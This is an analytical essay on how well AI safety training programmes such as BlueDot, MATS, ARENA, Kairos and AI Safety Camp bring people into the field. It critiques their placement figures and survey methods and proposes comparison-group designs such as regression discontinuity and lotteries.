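A person's job is easier to check than their opinions. Most people list their employer on LinkedIn, so organisers can find out where graduates work even if they never answer a survey. Organisers therefore usually measure a programme's success by the share of its graduates who now work on AI safety. That share depends heavily on whom they count, how long they wait and what they accept as AI safety work, and most publish only some of these details. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes and found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

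### Four effects on a career

A course can bring someone into AI safety who would otherwise have done something else. It can also help someone already heading there arrive sooner, for example by telling them about a fellowship they would have taken another year to find. Someone who would have taken the same job at the same time may do it better, perhaps because a mentor taught them to recognise a weak experiment. A researcher may also stay in their current job but work differently.

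After a course, a machine learning researcher at a company that releases open models might start checking whether a new model helps people with dangerous tasks before the company publishes the model's weights. Their employer and job title would stay the same, so a count of people who "work on AI safety" would miss the change.

Such a count also can't separate people who entered the field because of a course from people who would have entered anyway but did so sooner because of it. A course may add a whole career of work if the person would never have joined without it, but only six months if they would have joined six months later. People who expect AGI within a few years may still value those months highly. MATS told Thomas-Walters that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it does not aim to be the deciding factor in whether they get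 hired.

### The 2022 alignment course

The most informative count covers the 342 people offered places on the Cambridge organisers' 2022 alignment course. The organisers had asked applicants for a CV, any experience in AI safety and their career plans, and later judged from the answers that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety when they were accepted.

In January 2024, about two years after the course began, the same team, by then at BlueDot, surveyed the alumni. Staff also searched each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They concluded that 123 of the 342 alumni, or 36%, were working on AI safety roughly full-time, 105 more than at the start of the course. BlueDot published the share as 37%.

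This study's greatest strength is that its denominator includes everyone the organisers admitted, even people who dropped out or ignored the survey. BlueDot gives no response rate for the survey, but this matters less than usual because staff looked everyone up.

The definition of working on AI safety is weaker because BlueDot published no rule for deciding what counts, so the result depends on the judgement of people who had run the course. They also used different evidence at the two dates, an application form in 2022 and mainly a web search in 2024. Someone doing a little independent research might have left it off the form and then written a blog post about it two years later.

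BlueDot then divided the 105 newcomers by what they had written in their applications. Eighty-five had wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, either because they planned a different one or because they had no plans. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not be working in AI safety without the course, but at the end of the same account it credits the course with all 20.

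So BlueDot claims to have brought at most 6% of participants into the field. Based on survey answers from the other 85, it says the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them, but it doesn't say by how much.

The number 20 could be too high, because a person who applies for a course on AI alignment without any career plans may still be quite likely to end up in the field, especially if they are a student with two years to think about it. It could also be too low, because people often abandon tentative plans, and some of the 85 might have done so without the course.

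BlueDot expects its current courses to do better, arguing that its teaching has improved a great deal since 2022 and that more jobs are now open to graduates. That may be right, but there seems to be no similar study of a later round.

### The cost per additional worker

The 2022 course cost about £150,000, or £440 per student. The cost of each additional worker depends on how many of the newcomers would not have joined the field without the course.

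| Assumption | People credited to the course | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody would have entered the field without the course | 105 | £1,430 |
| Only the 20 with no earlier interest entered because of it | 20 | £7,500 |
| A bare majority of those 20 entered because of it | 11 | £13,700 |

The lowest cost is implausible, because 85 of the 105 had already said they wanted to work in AI safety. The £7,500 figure is calculated by giving the course full credit for 20 people and none for the other 85. It is a reasonable summary of BlueDot's claims, though "most of the 20" could mean as few as 11.

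Even £13,700 is less than a year's pay for almost any research job, but the calculation leaves out the participants' own time and what other programmes spent on the same people. In a fundraising appeal for MATS, Ryan Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, enough for about 70 places on the 2022 course. If someone took the course, did MATS and then found a job, both programmes can count that job as a success. This is probably common, since more than a fifth of 647 people who had done one of nine AI safety or governance fellowships had done at least one other.

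### Intentions in 2021 and BlueDot's current claims

After the summer 2021 round, the organisers asked participants how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been before the course. On average, the likelihood rose by 10%. The organisers don't make clear whether this means ten percentage points (from 40% to 50%, say) or a tenth of the starting figure (from 40% to 44%).

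The organisers asked both questions at the end because applicants have a reason to exaggerate their interest when they apply. But people who have just given up part of their summer may remember having been less interested than they were. Only about half of the participants returned the form. If the others had not changed their plans, the average rise for the whole round would be about half as large. The organisers knew of participants who had since gone to work at AI labs or won scholarships, but did not say how many.

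BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. It does not define an impactful role, give the number of graduates, or explain how it arrived at the figure.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot Impact's statement, on the page for its technical course, that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that "100s" of them now work on making AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, while several hundred is less than 10%. Both statements could be true if the 25% covers only recent graduates or people who answered a survey, or if it includes jobs that have little to do with AI. BlueDot could resolve this by publishing the numbers it used to calculate the 25%.

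### MATS

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, the earliest of which began in the winter of 2021–22. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS reports the combined figure of 78%, which is about 56 people.

The response rate implies about 157 alumni in all. If none of those who didn't reply were working on alignment, the true share working on it would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. The share depends almost as much on what counts as working on alignment. Counting only jobs and internships would reduce it from 78% to 49% among respondents. That count leaves out independent research, which often means living on short grants, and one person who had spent years applying for AI safety jobs told MATS that this had become too stressful.

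MATS also asked about the speed and quality of people's research. Since starting the programme, 68% had published something on alignment, most often a LessWrong post. Ten per cent said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% said that it had made a publication much better. Seventy-eight per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but MATS doesn't report these two very different answers separately.

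Some alumni described harm. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their machine learning job. Another strained their relationship with their doctoral supervisor by leaving for a while to work on something unrelated. A third came away feeling that they did not belong in the AI safety community.

Very few graduates seem to have gone on to make AI more capable. One of the 72 survey respondents reported doing this, and two others reported it in September 2024, too late for the published statistics. About 30 (4.5%) of the 647 fellowship alumni worked at the leading AI companies outside the safety teams, according to a rough estimate. Neither figure is precise. People who leave for a company's product team have little reason to answer a safety programme's survey, and a person's profile does not always show what they work on.

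A smaller follow-up suggests a harder job market. In 2024, 36 participants stayed on for four more months to finish their research, and MATS contacted 18 of them about five months after that. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some related work and three had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had this goal and achieved it, though one person had joined such a company in a technical role outside safety. MATS treated the unemployment as partly its own failure and planned more career coaching. With only 18 people in the sample, each person accounts for almost six percentage points.

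MATS received 123 replies to its newest alumni survey, in the third quarter of 2025, and analysed 106 of them. MATS doesn't report a response rate, but if Kidd's total of 446 alumni covers the same people, about 28% replied. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and that readers should treat the results as an upper limit.

The employment figures are inconsistent. According to the breakdown by programme, about 101 of the 106 respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and about 86 at a leading AI company, which would mean that at least 81 had done both. MATS's commentary puts the share at AI safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more, which is lower than the breakdown implies. The breakdown also places all four respondents from the 2024 extension at leading AI companies, a year or less after MATS had found no clear success of that kind. Overlapping categories or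 a processing error could explain these discrepancies, but either way the employment figures are not reliable enough to quote until MATS has checked them.

The respondents' reasons are more informative. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills should improve someone's work wherever they go, while a stronger CV may only decide which of two equally good applicants gets the job, although it also saves the employer some time.

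MATS now uses a higher headline figure. Kidd says that 80% of people who finished before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% have founded an organisation or team, but doesn't explain how MATS counted them. The founders may matter most. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that it almost certainly would not exist without MATS, but its creation would add only one person to a count of graduates with jobs.

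Other fellowships advertise similar results. Thomas-Walters found that LASR Labs, which trains AI safety researchers, claims 90%, and that the Talos Fellowship, which works on AI policy, claims 70%. Talos gives the numbers behind its percentage, 58 of 83 alumni.

### ARENA and Kairos

All 26 people who finished ARENA's programming course in May and June 2026 answered its surveys. ARENA surveyed them just before the course and again on the last day, so the results don't cover what they did afterwards.

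On the last day, six participants had a full-time AI safety job due to start within four months, but all six had secured it before the course began. Another six were being considered for jobs, and ARENA credits the course for two of these opportunities. Eight more were applying, five planned to apply later and one intended to work in a neighbouring field. ARENA therefore could not yet name a job that anyone had got because of the course. Few people can apply for a job and get it in five weeks, so the last day is a bad time to measure the course's effect on careers.

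The January and February round had similar results. ARENA reports that four of the 29 participants were being considered for jobs, one of them because of the course. Another 24 were applying for jobs or planning to, and one already worked on alignment part-time and intended to stay part-time.

ARENA also asked participants how confident they were that AI safety was right for them. The average rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 in the earlier round and from 7.4 to 8.7 in the later one. The later group's larger rise reflects its lower starting point, since both groups finished at the same level, though ARENA treats it as a sign that the course helps people test whether the field suits them.

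Participants in the later round thought that the material ARENA taught in four weeks would have taken them 9.6 weeks to learn alone. If they are right, the course saves a motivated person more than a month. One participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, rather than learning it faster.

Kairos waited longer before counting, and identified about 80 people who took full-time roles at "core AI safety organizations" after one of its programmes. An AI agent searched for all past participants, and staff then checked each apparent success by hand. Kairos's standard is stricter than MATS's because it requires a full-time role at an organisation Kairos considers committed to safety, while MATS also counts independent research.

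Kairos doesn't say how many participants it searched for, so the 80 can't be turned into a success rate. Its two main programmes had 374 places in autumn 2025, counting SPAR's mentees and Pathfinder's organisers. Eighty out of 374 would be 21%, but Kairos had also run several other rounds, so the true rate must be lower, perhaps much lower. A low rate would not be surprising, since many participants are still students.

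Kairos believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of the 80. It points out that many of them had taken part in no other AI safety programme. It also surveys participants before and after they take part, but it has not published those surveys.

Kairos also reports that its most promising participants (for SPAR, this might mean the top tenth) now take about five to nine months to start having an impact, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. Kairos thinks the main reason is a greater sense of urgency, which leads people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. If that is right, people may be entering the field sooner more because of the news than because of the programme.

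### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, paid an outside group, Arb Research, to assess it. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), Arb looked up 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth or sixth camp, all held online. It counted those who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but something afterwards, excluding the camp project and any work that followed from it.

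Twenty-one people met that test. The researchers then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. Publications are a sensible measure for a research programme because anyone can check them. But the test misses people who went into policy or engineering and never published, and it may include people who began writing ordinary AI papers.

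The researchers also surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 of the 249 (about 10%) replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. That is 17% of those who replied, or 1.6% of all participants if it was pivotal for nobody else. Eight others said it had given them a nudge in a direction they were already taking.

Arb Research estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, and gave that range a 70% chance of being right. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 leaves out the best and worst cases.

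Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclose that Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Leech also appears in the assessment as a typical researcher produced by the camp. Holton did the investigation independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. Holton and Yagudin still published unflattering estimates, including the 1.6%.

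Arb's estimate of 5% to 10% is close to BlueDot's 6% for the 2022 course. This is mildly reassuring, because BlueDot started from people's career plans and Arb from their publications. But both figures still depend on someone's judgement of what a stranger would have done without the training.

### Researchers who keep their jobs

All five programmes try to measure entry into the field, but they are much less consistent about the other effects on a career.

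| Programme | Entering the field | Entering sooner | Doing better work | Changing practice in an existing job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 course | Counted before and after | Survey comments | Survey comments | Not measured |
| MATS, 2024 survey | Counted afterwards only | Months saved on publications | Quality of publications, skills | A few comments |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | Jobs and plans on the last day | Time saved in learning | Skills, rated by participants | Not measured |
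| Kairos | About 80 placements | Estimate for the most promising | Not reported | Not reported |
| AI Safety Camp, assessed by Arb Research | First publications, survey | Not measured | Help with research skills, rated by participants | Not measured |

The last column matters most for established machine learning researchers. Many of them have secure jobs and students to supervise, and do not want to leave. A course that leads ten of them to test their models more carefully may do more good than one that helps a single graduate into a junior safety job, but none of the published placement counts would include those ten researchers.

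BlueDot Impact tells researchers who already publish or work at an AI lab that its technical course will show them where their skills would have the most impact. A researcher who then changed topics but stayed in the same job would not have landed a new role, so the 25% that BlueDot advertises would probably not include them.

A few reports suggest that such changes happen. One person who answered the 2024 MATS survey had interested others at their university in alignment, and their adviser was about to offer a course on safety. Another had gone back to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to build it around an idea from MATS. Some researchers Gates interviewed also said the conversation had led them to do something new at work. People reported getting involved in AI safety faster after Arkose's calls, which could mean a new job, a new research topic or just more reading.

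Measuring changes in practice would take only slightly more effort than looking up employers. Before a course and again a year later, organisers could ask researchers which dangerous uses they tested for in the last model or paper they released, who outside the team checked the results, and whether any findings delayed its release. Much of this is public, so someone could compare the answers with the published paper instead of relying on researchers' memories. For a researcher who trains models, one extra test in the second paper would be better evidence of a change than a high score for enjoying the course.

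## How much of the change the courses cause

Knowing what a graduate did after a course doesn't reveal what they would have done without it. One of the people who ran the Cambridge courses concluded in 2024 that organisers could never know which steps graduates took because of a course, since people sign up for subjects that already interest them. This is true of any one graduate, but organisers can estimate a course's effect on a large enough group by also following similar people who did not take it.

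### Why job figures overstate the effect

Most people who apply for these courses are already heading towards AI safety. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who examined 17 programmes in 2026, suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway, and that MATS may be measuring its selection of participants rather than its effect on them. The 30% figure is consistent with that explanation, but it could also mean that the programme is so useful that people would do it unpaid.

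The programmes pick the strongest applicants, and some have become far more selective. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and reports that its fellows' technical ability rose over the same period. If recent fellows find better jobs than early ones did, stricter selection could explain all of the improvement.

The field has also grown. When employers create more AI safety jobs, more people get them, whether or not they took a course. Comparing the number of graduates in these jobs before and after a course therefore mixes the course's effect with the effect of this growth.

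Asking people what influenced them doesn't establish how much of the change the courses cause. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, who makes grants for this kind of training at Coefficient Giving, describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Each listed the four main influences on their career, and 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded. University groups were the most common answer (25%), while six people named MATS and five named the online AGI safety course.

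Bergal warns that the team found respondents haphazardly, partly through organisations that do this kind of training, and that people may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient Giving was asking. More fundamentally, the survey left out people who took the same courses and went into something else. Without them, nobody can tell whether a course that five people named changed the careers of five participants out of ten or five out of a thousand.

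Bergal also collected individual stories, and some are persuasive. Neel Nanda, who now does safety research at Google DeepMind, had been fairly sure he would go into finance. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker, would probably have reached AI governance eventually, but got there much faster thanks to a grant and a fellowship. Bergal admits to partly cherry-picking the stories, so they show that such effects happen but are weak evidence of how often.

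### The audit of 17 programmes

Thomas-Walters was new to AI safety, had not attended any of the programmes and had no stake in them. The audit covered what each programme had published about its own results. An AI model did the first search and extracted the findings, and Thomas-Walters then checked every figure against the live page.

The 17 were MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, PIBBSS, SPAR, Pathfinder, the Global Challenges Project, Kairos, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, Apart Research, Talos, Astra, Anthropic Fellows, MARS, ERA Cambridge and the Horizon Fellowship. Kairos runs both SPAR and Pathfinder, so three of the entries belong to one organisation.

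| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| Its measures of success, chosen before a round began | 0 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

The zero in the first row matters most, because a programme can report its response rate, costs and caveats and still not know how its participants would have fared without it. The programmes that mentioned what would have happened otherwise had only asked their participants. MATS cautions that its alumni's views on this are subjective and not a controlled estimate.

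The audit covers only published evidence, so a programme could have better evidence that it hasn't published. But Kairos's unpublished surveys cover only participants, so they would not fill the gap in the first row.

Thomas-Walters also noticed that the programmes with the most money seemed to share the least detail. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, replied that the camp probably commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money. He added that MATS has the most money of the 17 programmes and shares a lot of data. These few examples aren't enough to show whether better-funded programmes share less.

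Most of these programmes have near misses, though they will be harder to find at some than at others. Thomas-Walters goes too far in claiming in the audit that all the programmes reject a large majority of applicants and score them numerically, so that each has a ready-made group of near misses. The organisers of the 2022 alignment course offered places to about three quarters of applicants, and SPAR lets each mentor choose which applicants to accept.

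Soon after the audit, ML4Good, which was not among the 17, published an impact assessment it had previously used only to apply for funding, and said the audit had prompted it to do so. The assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats, and ML4Good chose its measures before surveying its alumni. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next round.

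### Whether someone else would have filled the post

Even an accurate estimate of how many people a course brings into AI safety jobs would not account for the people who would otherwise have been hired. Suppose a graduate gets a research post that would otherwise have gone to a runner-up who is 90% as productive and could have started on the same day. The employer gains only a tenth of the graduate's output. The full effect also depends on what the runner-up does next, such as taking another safety job or returning to ordinary software work.

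A course therefore adds most when it prepares people for jobs that employers struggle to fill. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organisations mainly lacked senior people who could supervise others. Some had the money to hire juniors but nobody with time to train them, so they hired only people who could work almost alone from the start. A few large organisations had enough supervisors but faced internal limits on headcount.

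Interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it. They thought judgement about which research is worth doing would become more valuable. For governance work, they wanted people who knew from experience how a government works. These findings are impressions rather than counts, and few of the interviews concerned governance. Still, MATS mostly trains junior researchers, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard it is for employers to absorb them.

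Most training has been for research roles. Research fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while about seven fellowships for other roles, such as managers, grantmakers and operations staff, would produce around 300. Organisations say hundreds of people apply for operations jobs but almost none are suitable, particularly for senior posts. So a new junior researcher probably displaces someone similar, while a new head of operations may well fill a post that had no other suitable candidate.

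The case for courses is stronger when they bring in established machine learning researchers. A researcher who moves into AI safety and can supervise five juniors may make it possible to hire them. Arkose, which tried hardest to reach such researchers, closed for lack of money. Founders are also hard to replace because they create jobs, but a new organisation needs funding that might have paid for jobs elsewhere.

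Employers could supply much of the missing evidence. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, at the time of hiring, who the other finalists were and what the organisation would have done if the person hired had not applied. Career advisers at 80,000 Hours have come closest to collecting this evidence. They identified 15 people they had found for employers who were not otherwise considering them. Without the advisers, those employers would have hired someone else or nobody, but this evidence doesn't show how much worse off they would have been.

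A programme can be useful to employers even if it adds nobody to the field. MATS's interviewees trusted a reference from a colleague they knew more than they trusted interviews, credentials or publications. A fellowship gives a mentor months to observe someone, which saves the next employer some of the work of assessing them.

### Two programmes that followed up rejected applicants

Small organisations in neighbouring fields have already made the comparison the audit looked for. Impact Academy ran a free six-month programme for 21 students and young professionals who wanted careers that would do a lot of good. It then sent a survey, with a $20 gift card, to the 30 best applicants it had turned down, and 14 replied.

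Of the fellows who answered, 92% said they had changed their careers in ways they thought would increase their impact, as did 71% of the rejected applicants. Most people like the fellows were apparently making such changes anyway, so the fellows' figure alone would have overstated the programme's effect.

The gap of 21 percentage points isn't reliable either. With so few people, its margin of error is more than 25 points. The fellows were also the applicants Impact Academy had liked best. And the 16 rejected applicants who didn't reply may have changed less than the 14 who replied.

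Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes a more careful attempt to measure the effect of a residential course for teenagers in 2023. An outside researcher helped compare accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones three months later, adjusting for differences between the two groups. They found some positive changes, but too few to seem worth the cost, and Leaf stopped planning residential courses.

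Because it used a comparison group, Leaf avoided repeating a residential course that it had good reason to think would work. But it then expanded its online courses mainly because many people applied and participants reported changing their plans, which is an easier test than the one the residential course had failed.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

Thomas-Walters proposes a stricter version of the same idea, called regression discontinuity. If a programme's admission cutoff is 70 out of 100, an applicant who scores 71 gets in and one who scores 69 does not, though they are probably much alike. If applicants just above the cutoff do noticeably better afterwards than those just below it, the programme is the likely reason.

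An evaluator would work through five steps:

1. Take the application scores from a past round, along with the cut-off.
2. Keep the applicants whose scores fall within a narrow range on either side of it.
3. Find out who has a full-time AI safety job 18 months after the admission decision.
4. On each side separately, draw the line that best describes how the chance of having such a job rises with the score.
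5. Extend both lines to the cut-off and measure the gap between them.

In symbols, let Y be 1 for someone with such a job and 0 for everyone else, S the application score and c the cut-off. The effect is the jump in the expected value of Y at c:

effect = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s]

The first term is the share of applicants with safety jobs as scores fall towards the cut-off, c, from above. The second is the share as scores rise towards c from below. The method assumes that without the programme, the share would have risen gradually as applicants got stronger, with no jump at c.

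The cut-off does not have to be arbitrary. Someone from ML4Good said that the organisation sometimes accepts everyone who meets a fixed standard, and would have run a course for 25 people if 25 had met it. The method works just as well with a fixed standard, provided that staff stick to it. If they move favoured applicants above the cut-off, the people just above it will differ from those just below. An evaluator can look for signs of this, such as an unusual number of scores just above the cut-off, or better CVs among the people there.

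Admission scores are imprecise. An analysis of five rounds of applications to MATS (2026) found that the contents of applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in the three rounds it tested. A coding test predicted admission but not mentors' ratings. These results somewhat understate the value of selection, because mentors rated only admitted applicants, and someone who got in despite a poor coding score was probably strong in other ways. Even so, a difference of a point or two near the cut-off must mean very little.

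### An invented example

Suppose that 100 people scored just above the cut-off and joined the programme, and another 100 scored just below and did not. Eighteen months later, 18% of the first group and 12% of the second have AI safety jobs. These numbers are invented, but the difference of six percentage points is close to the share of participants that BlueDot and Arb Research credited to training.

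The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.099

or about 10 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 16. A careless reader might conclude that the programme doesn't work, when the study was just too small to tell. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of six points, it would need about 550 people on each side.

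This calculation is optimistic because it compares the two groups as if chance alone had divided them. Regression discontinuity also requires estimating a sloping line for each group and its height at the cutoff, the edge of the data, where the line is least certain. If scores are spread evenly and the lines are straight, the margin of error doubles to about 20 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the study would need four times as many, or about 2,200 on each side.

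An evaluator could compare the two groups without using the lines, as Thomas-Walters suggests for small programmes. But part of the difference would then come from one group having stronger applicants to begin with, so the comparison would probably overstate the programme's effect.

### Choosing the right cut-off

Programmes that select applicants in several stages have more than one cut-off, and not all are useful for measuring the programme's effect. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. It used a score based on their applications to choose the 600 or so who could apply to individual mentors, and about 120 eventually received offers.

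Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off at 600 would reveal nothing about the effect of MATS, even though there are hundreds of people on either side. Mentors almost never ranked the lowest-scoring applicants among the 600, so those just above the line had a close to zero chance of joining, nearly the same as those just below it.

Mentors later made the decisive selection by ranking the remaining applicants. MATS put about 63 people on a waiting list, and they are a far better comparison group for the last people to receive offers. However, one round has too few of them to detect an effect of six points.

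### Pooling, second chances and consent

A programme with 20 people close to the cut-off on each side would need 28 rounds to reach 550 per side. Programmes could get there sooner by combining their data. Each would measure applicants' distance from its own cut-off, and all would have to agree on what counts as an AI safety job and when to check whether applicants have one. An evaluator would then estimate the difference between the two sides within each programme and average the results.

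An average across programmes would show whether they tend to work, but it could hide one excellent programme among several useless ones. Many people apply to more than one programme, so some would be counted more than once. BlueDot may be large enough to run a study alone, at least if its current scoring system produces a clear cut-off.

Some rejected applicants apply again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Some people in any rejected group will therefore take the programme later, and some accepted people will turn it down. If 90% of those just above the cut-off eventually take part, and so do 10% of those just below, being above the cut-off raises attendance by only 80 percentage points. Dividing the six-point difference in jobs by 0.8 gives an effect of 7.5 points for the people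 whose attendance depended on the decision.

Other people will join a different programme, and if it works equally well, the comparison may show no difference even though both programmes help. A funder could rightly use that result to decide whether one more fellowship is worth having alongside the existing ones, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that fellowships in general do no good.

Using the data also raises a question of consent. Applicants gave their details to get a place, and most probably didn't expect anyone to look up their careers two years later. Thomas-Walters says that a programme should either ask past applicants for permission or document a legitimate reason for using the data, as European data protection law allows. It should also replace names with codes and report nothing about individuals. For future rounds, a tick box on the application form would be enough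 to get consent.

Asking past applicants to take part could bias the results, because the people who agree may be the ones whose careers went well. The tick box on the application form is better, because people answer it before they know whether they got in.

Programmes also have a stake in the result. One reader of the audit worried that a programme could run the study privately and publish it only if the result was favourable. Thomas-Walters recommends publishing the definitions and the planned analysis before anyone sees the data. The person who judges what counts as a safety job should not know who was admitted, so the programme's name should be removed from each CV first.

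### Random assignment

A lottery gives a more reliable answer with fewer people. Mathematica's *An Impact that Lasts* reports on 1,177 children who entered lotteries for 13 oversubscribed American middle schools in 2008 or 2009. Because chance decided who received an offer, the children with and without offers were similar on average in their earlier test scores. They were also similar in parental support and motivation, which are hard to measure, and differences in motivation are what make AI safety courses so hard to evaluate.

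Such trials can also study adults. *Applying to International Opportunity* (Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen, 2026) used one to test whether mentoring and financial help benefit high-achieving Africans applying to graduate schools abroad. Much like applicants for an AI safety fellowship, these people are talented and at an important point in their careers.

A lottery doesn't need the two sloping lines, so the example above would again require about 550 people per group instead of 2,200. It can also estimate the effect for everyone who meets the standard, whereas regression discontinuity estimates it only for people near the cut-off. But a lottery has to start with a future round, and some excellent applicants would lose their places to weaker ones.

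A programme could partly solve the last problem by using a lottery only for borderline applicants. With 100 places, it could admit its top 60 applicants as usual and draw lots among the next 80 for the other 40 places. The strongest applicants would still get in, and each round would provide 40 lottery winners and 40 losers to compare. One reader of the audit suggested telling applicants about the lottery in advance and giving the losers a certificate saying they had qualified.

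Introductory courses have an even easier option, because they run so often. BlueDot could randomly choose some accepted applicants to start two months after the rest. Testing both groups just before the second group starts would show what the course had taught the first, without turning anyone away. Two months is too short to see much effect on careers, though.

### MATS's reply

Kidd's main reply was that MATS picks the strongest applicants because it aims for speed. Kidd presumed that any of them with a better option, such as a job at a leading safety organisation, would take it instead.

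Thomas-Walters answered that it is easier to test whether a program gets people into AI safety sooner than whether it causes them to enter the field at all. An evaluator could measure how many months applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off took to get their first AI safety job. If near misses took 14 months and fellows took 8, MATS could claim that it sped up entry by an average of six months per person, with far more confidence than it can from asking alumni.

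Kidd objected more strongly to a lottery. Kidd expects AGI within a few years, so a round with slightly weaker fellows could do lasting damage, mostly by wasting good mentors' time. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and Kidd said MATS cannot make them accept anyone else. The results that matter most, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

These are fair reasons for MATS not to randomise its best applicants, but they hardly apply to Thomas-Walters's proposal, which uses decisions mentors have already made and would not change who gets a place. MATS is also well able to analyse its own data. Its 2026 admissions study contains 31 separate analyses, but none of its main findings is about what happened to the applicants MATS rejected.

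Another objection is that comparing the 15th and 16th applicants for a course of 15 would miss most of its value. The ML4Good commenter guessed that the top three participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined. When another reader raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway. Both could be right, but regression discontinuity can't be used to measure the effect on the strongest participants, because no similar applicants fell below the cut-off. A funder could use it to help decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but would need other evidence to judge whether the first 60 were worth the money.

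Kidd added that funders already look into these questions. Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has not published the investigations. Kidd thought such work might be better than an independent evaluation, because few evaluators have the expertise to judge AI safety research. Nobody can directly observe whether the research achieves its ultimate aim of preventing a catastrophe, and people in the field disagree about whether some well-known safety methods have helped at all.

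Judging whether research matters requires expertise, but finding out whether a rejected applicant has a job in AI safety mostly requires checking LinkedIn. A reader pointed out that choosing good grants is a different task from measuring what a programme causes. GiveWell, which recommends charities, relies on specialists' trials for that measurement. Coefficient Giving may have done excellent work, but while that work stays private, other funders can't check it and other programmes can't learn from it.

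Kidd agreed that an independent evaluation by a capable team would be best, and would gladly fund one if that were not a conflict of interest. Meanwhile, MATS was preparing a new analysis of its impact. The applications it has already studied go back to 2024, so the people it turned down that year have had well over 18 months to find another way into the field.

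## What teaching material is missing

The most serious gap in the teaching material is the lack of a widely used test of AI safety knowledge. Without one, an evaluator can find out where a course's graduates and rejected applicants work, but has no standard way to compare what they know. The next most serious problem is how quickly readings go out of date. Lecturers and organisers also lack several smaller things, though fewer than in 2022.

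### Two gaps that have mostly closed

After the 2022 reading pilot, its organisers asked for more short technical introductions for machine learning researchers. Several now exist. *Self-study* lists a 75-minute Google DeepMind course with recorded talks, exercises and a workbook, and a longer doctoral-level survey from the Center for AI Safety. Barak's Harvard lectures are on YouTube. Organisers can use these instead of writing their own, but nobody seems to have repeated the pilot with them, so it is unclear whether researchers would prefer them to the 2022 essays.

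Governance teaching for technical people stayed scarce for longer. Of the 24 resources listed on *Self-study* in May 2026, 15 were labelled "technical alignment" and four "governance", and only one of those four covered governance alone. BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance* now fills most of this gap. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) also devotes one of its nine chapters to governance, covering topics from the control of chips and data to international agreements.

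Law is still missing from the teaching material. When Barak published a *Call for suggestions* before the first Harvard course, someone who teaches AI safety to philosophy students replied with a list of legal papers, some of them the lecturer's own. The papers covered lawsuits as a way to deter catastrophic risks, taxes that reward safer development, and AI agents built to obey the law. A technical course could build a decent week from that list, so filling the gap requires more editing than new writing.

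### Problems sorted by specialism

Lists of open problems are easy to find. Casper and Mindermann updated theirs after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, partly to account for autonomous agents. Researchers will have more trouble finding the two or three problems on such a list that suit what they already know.

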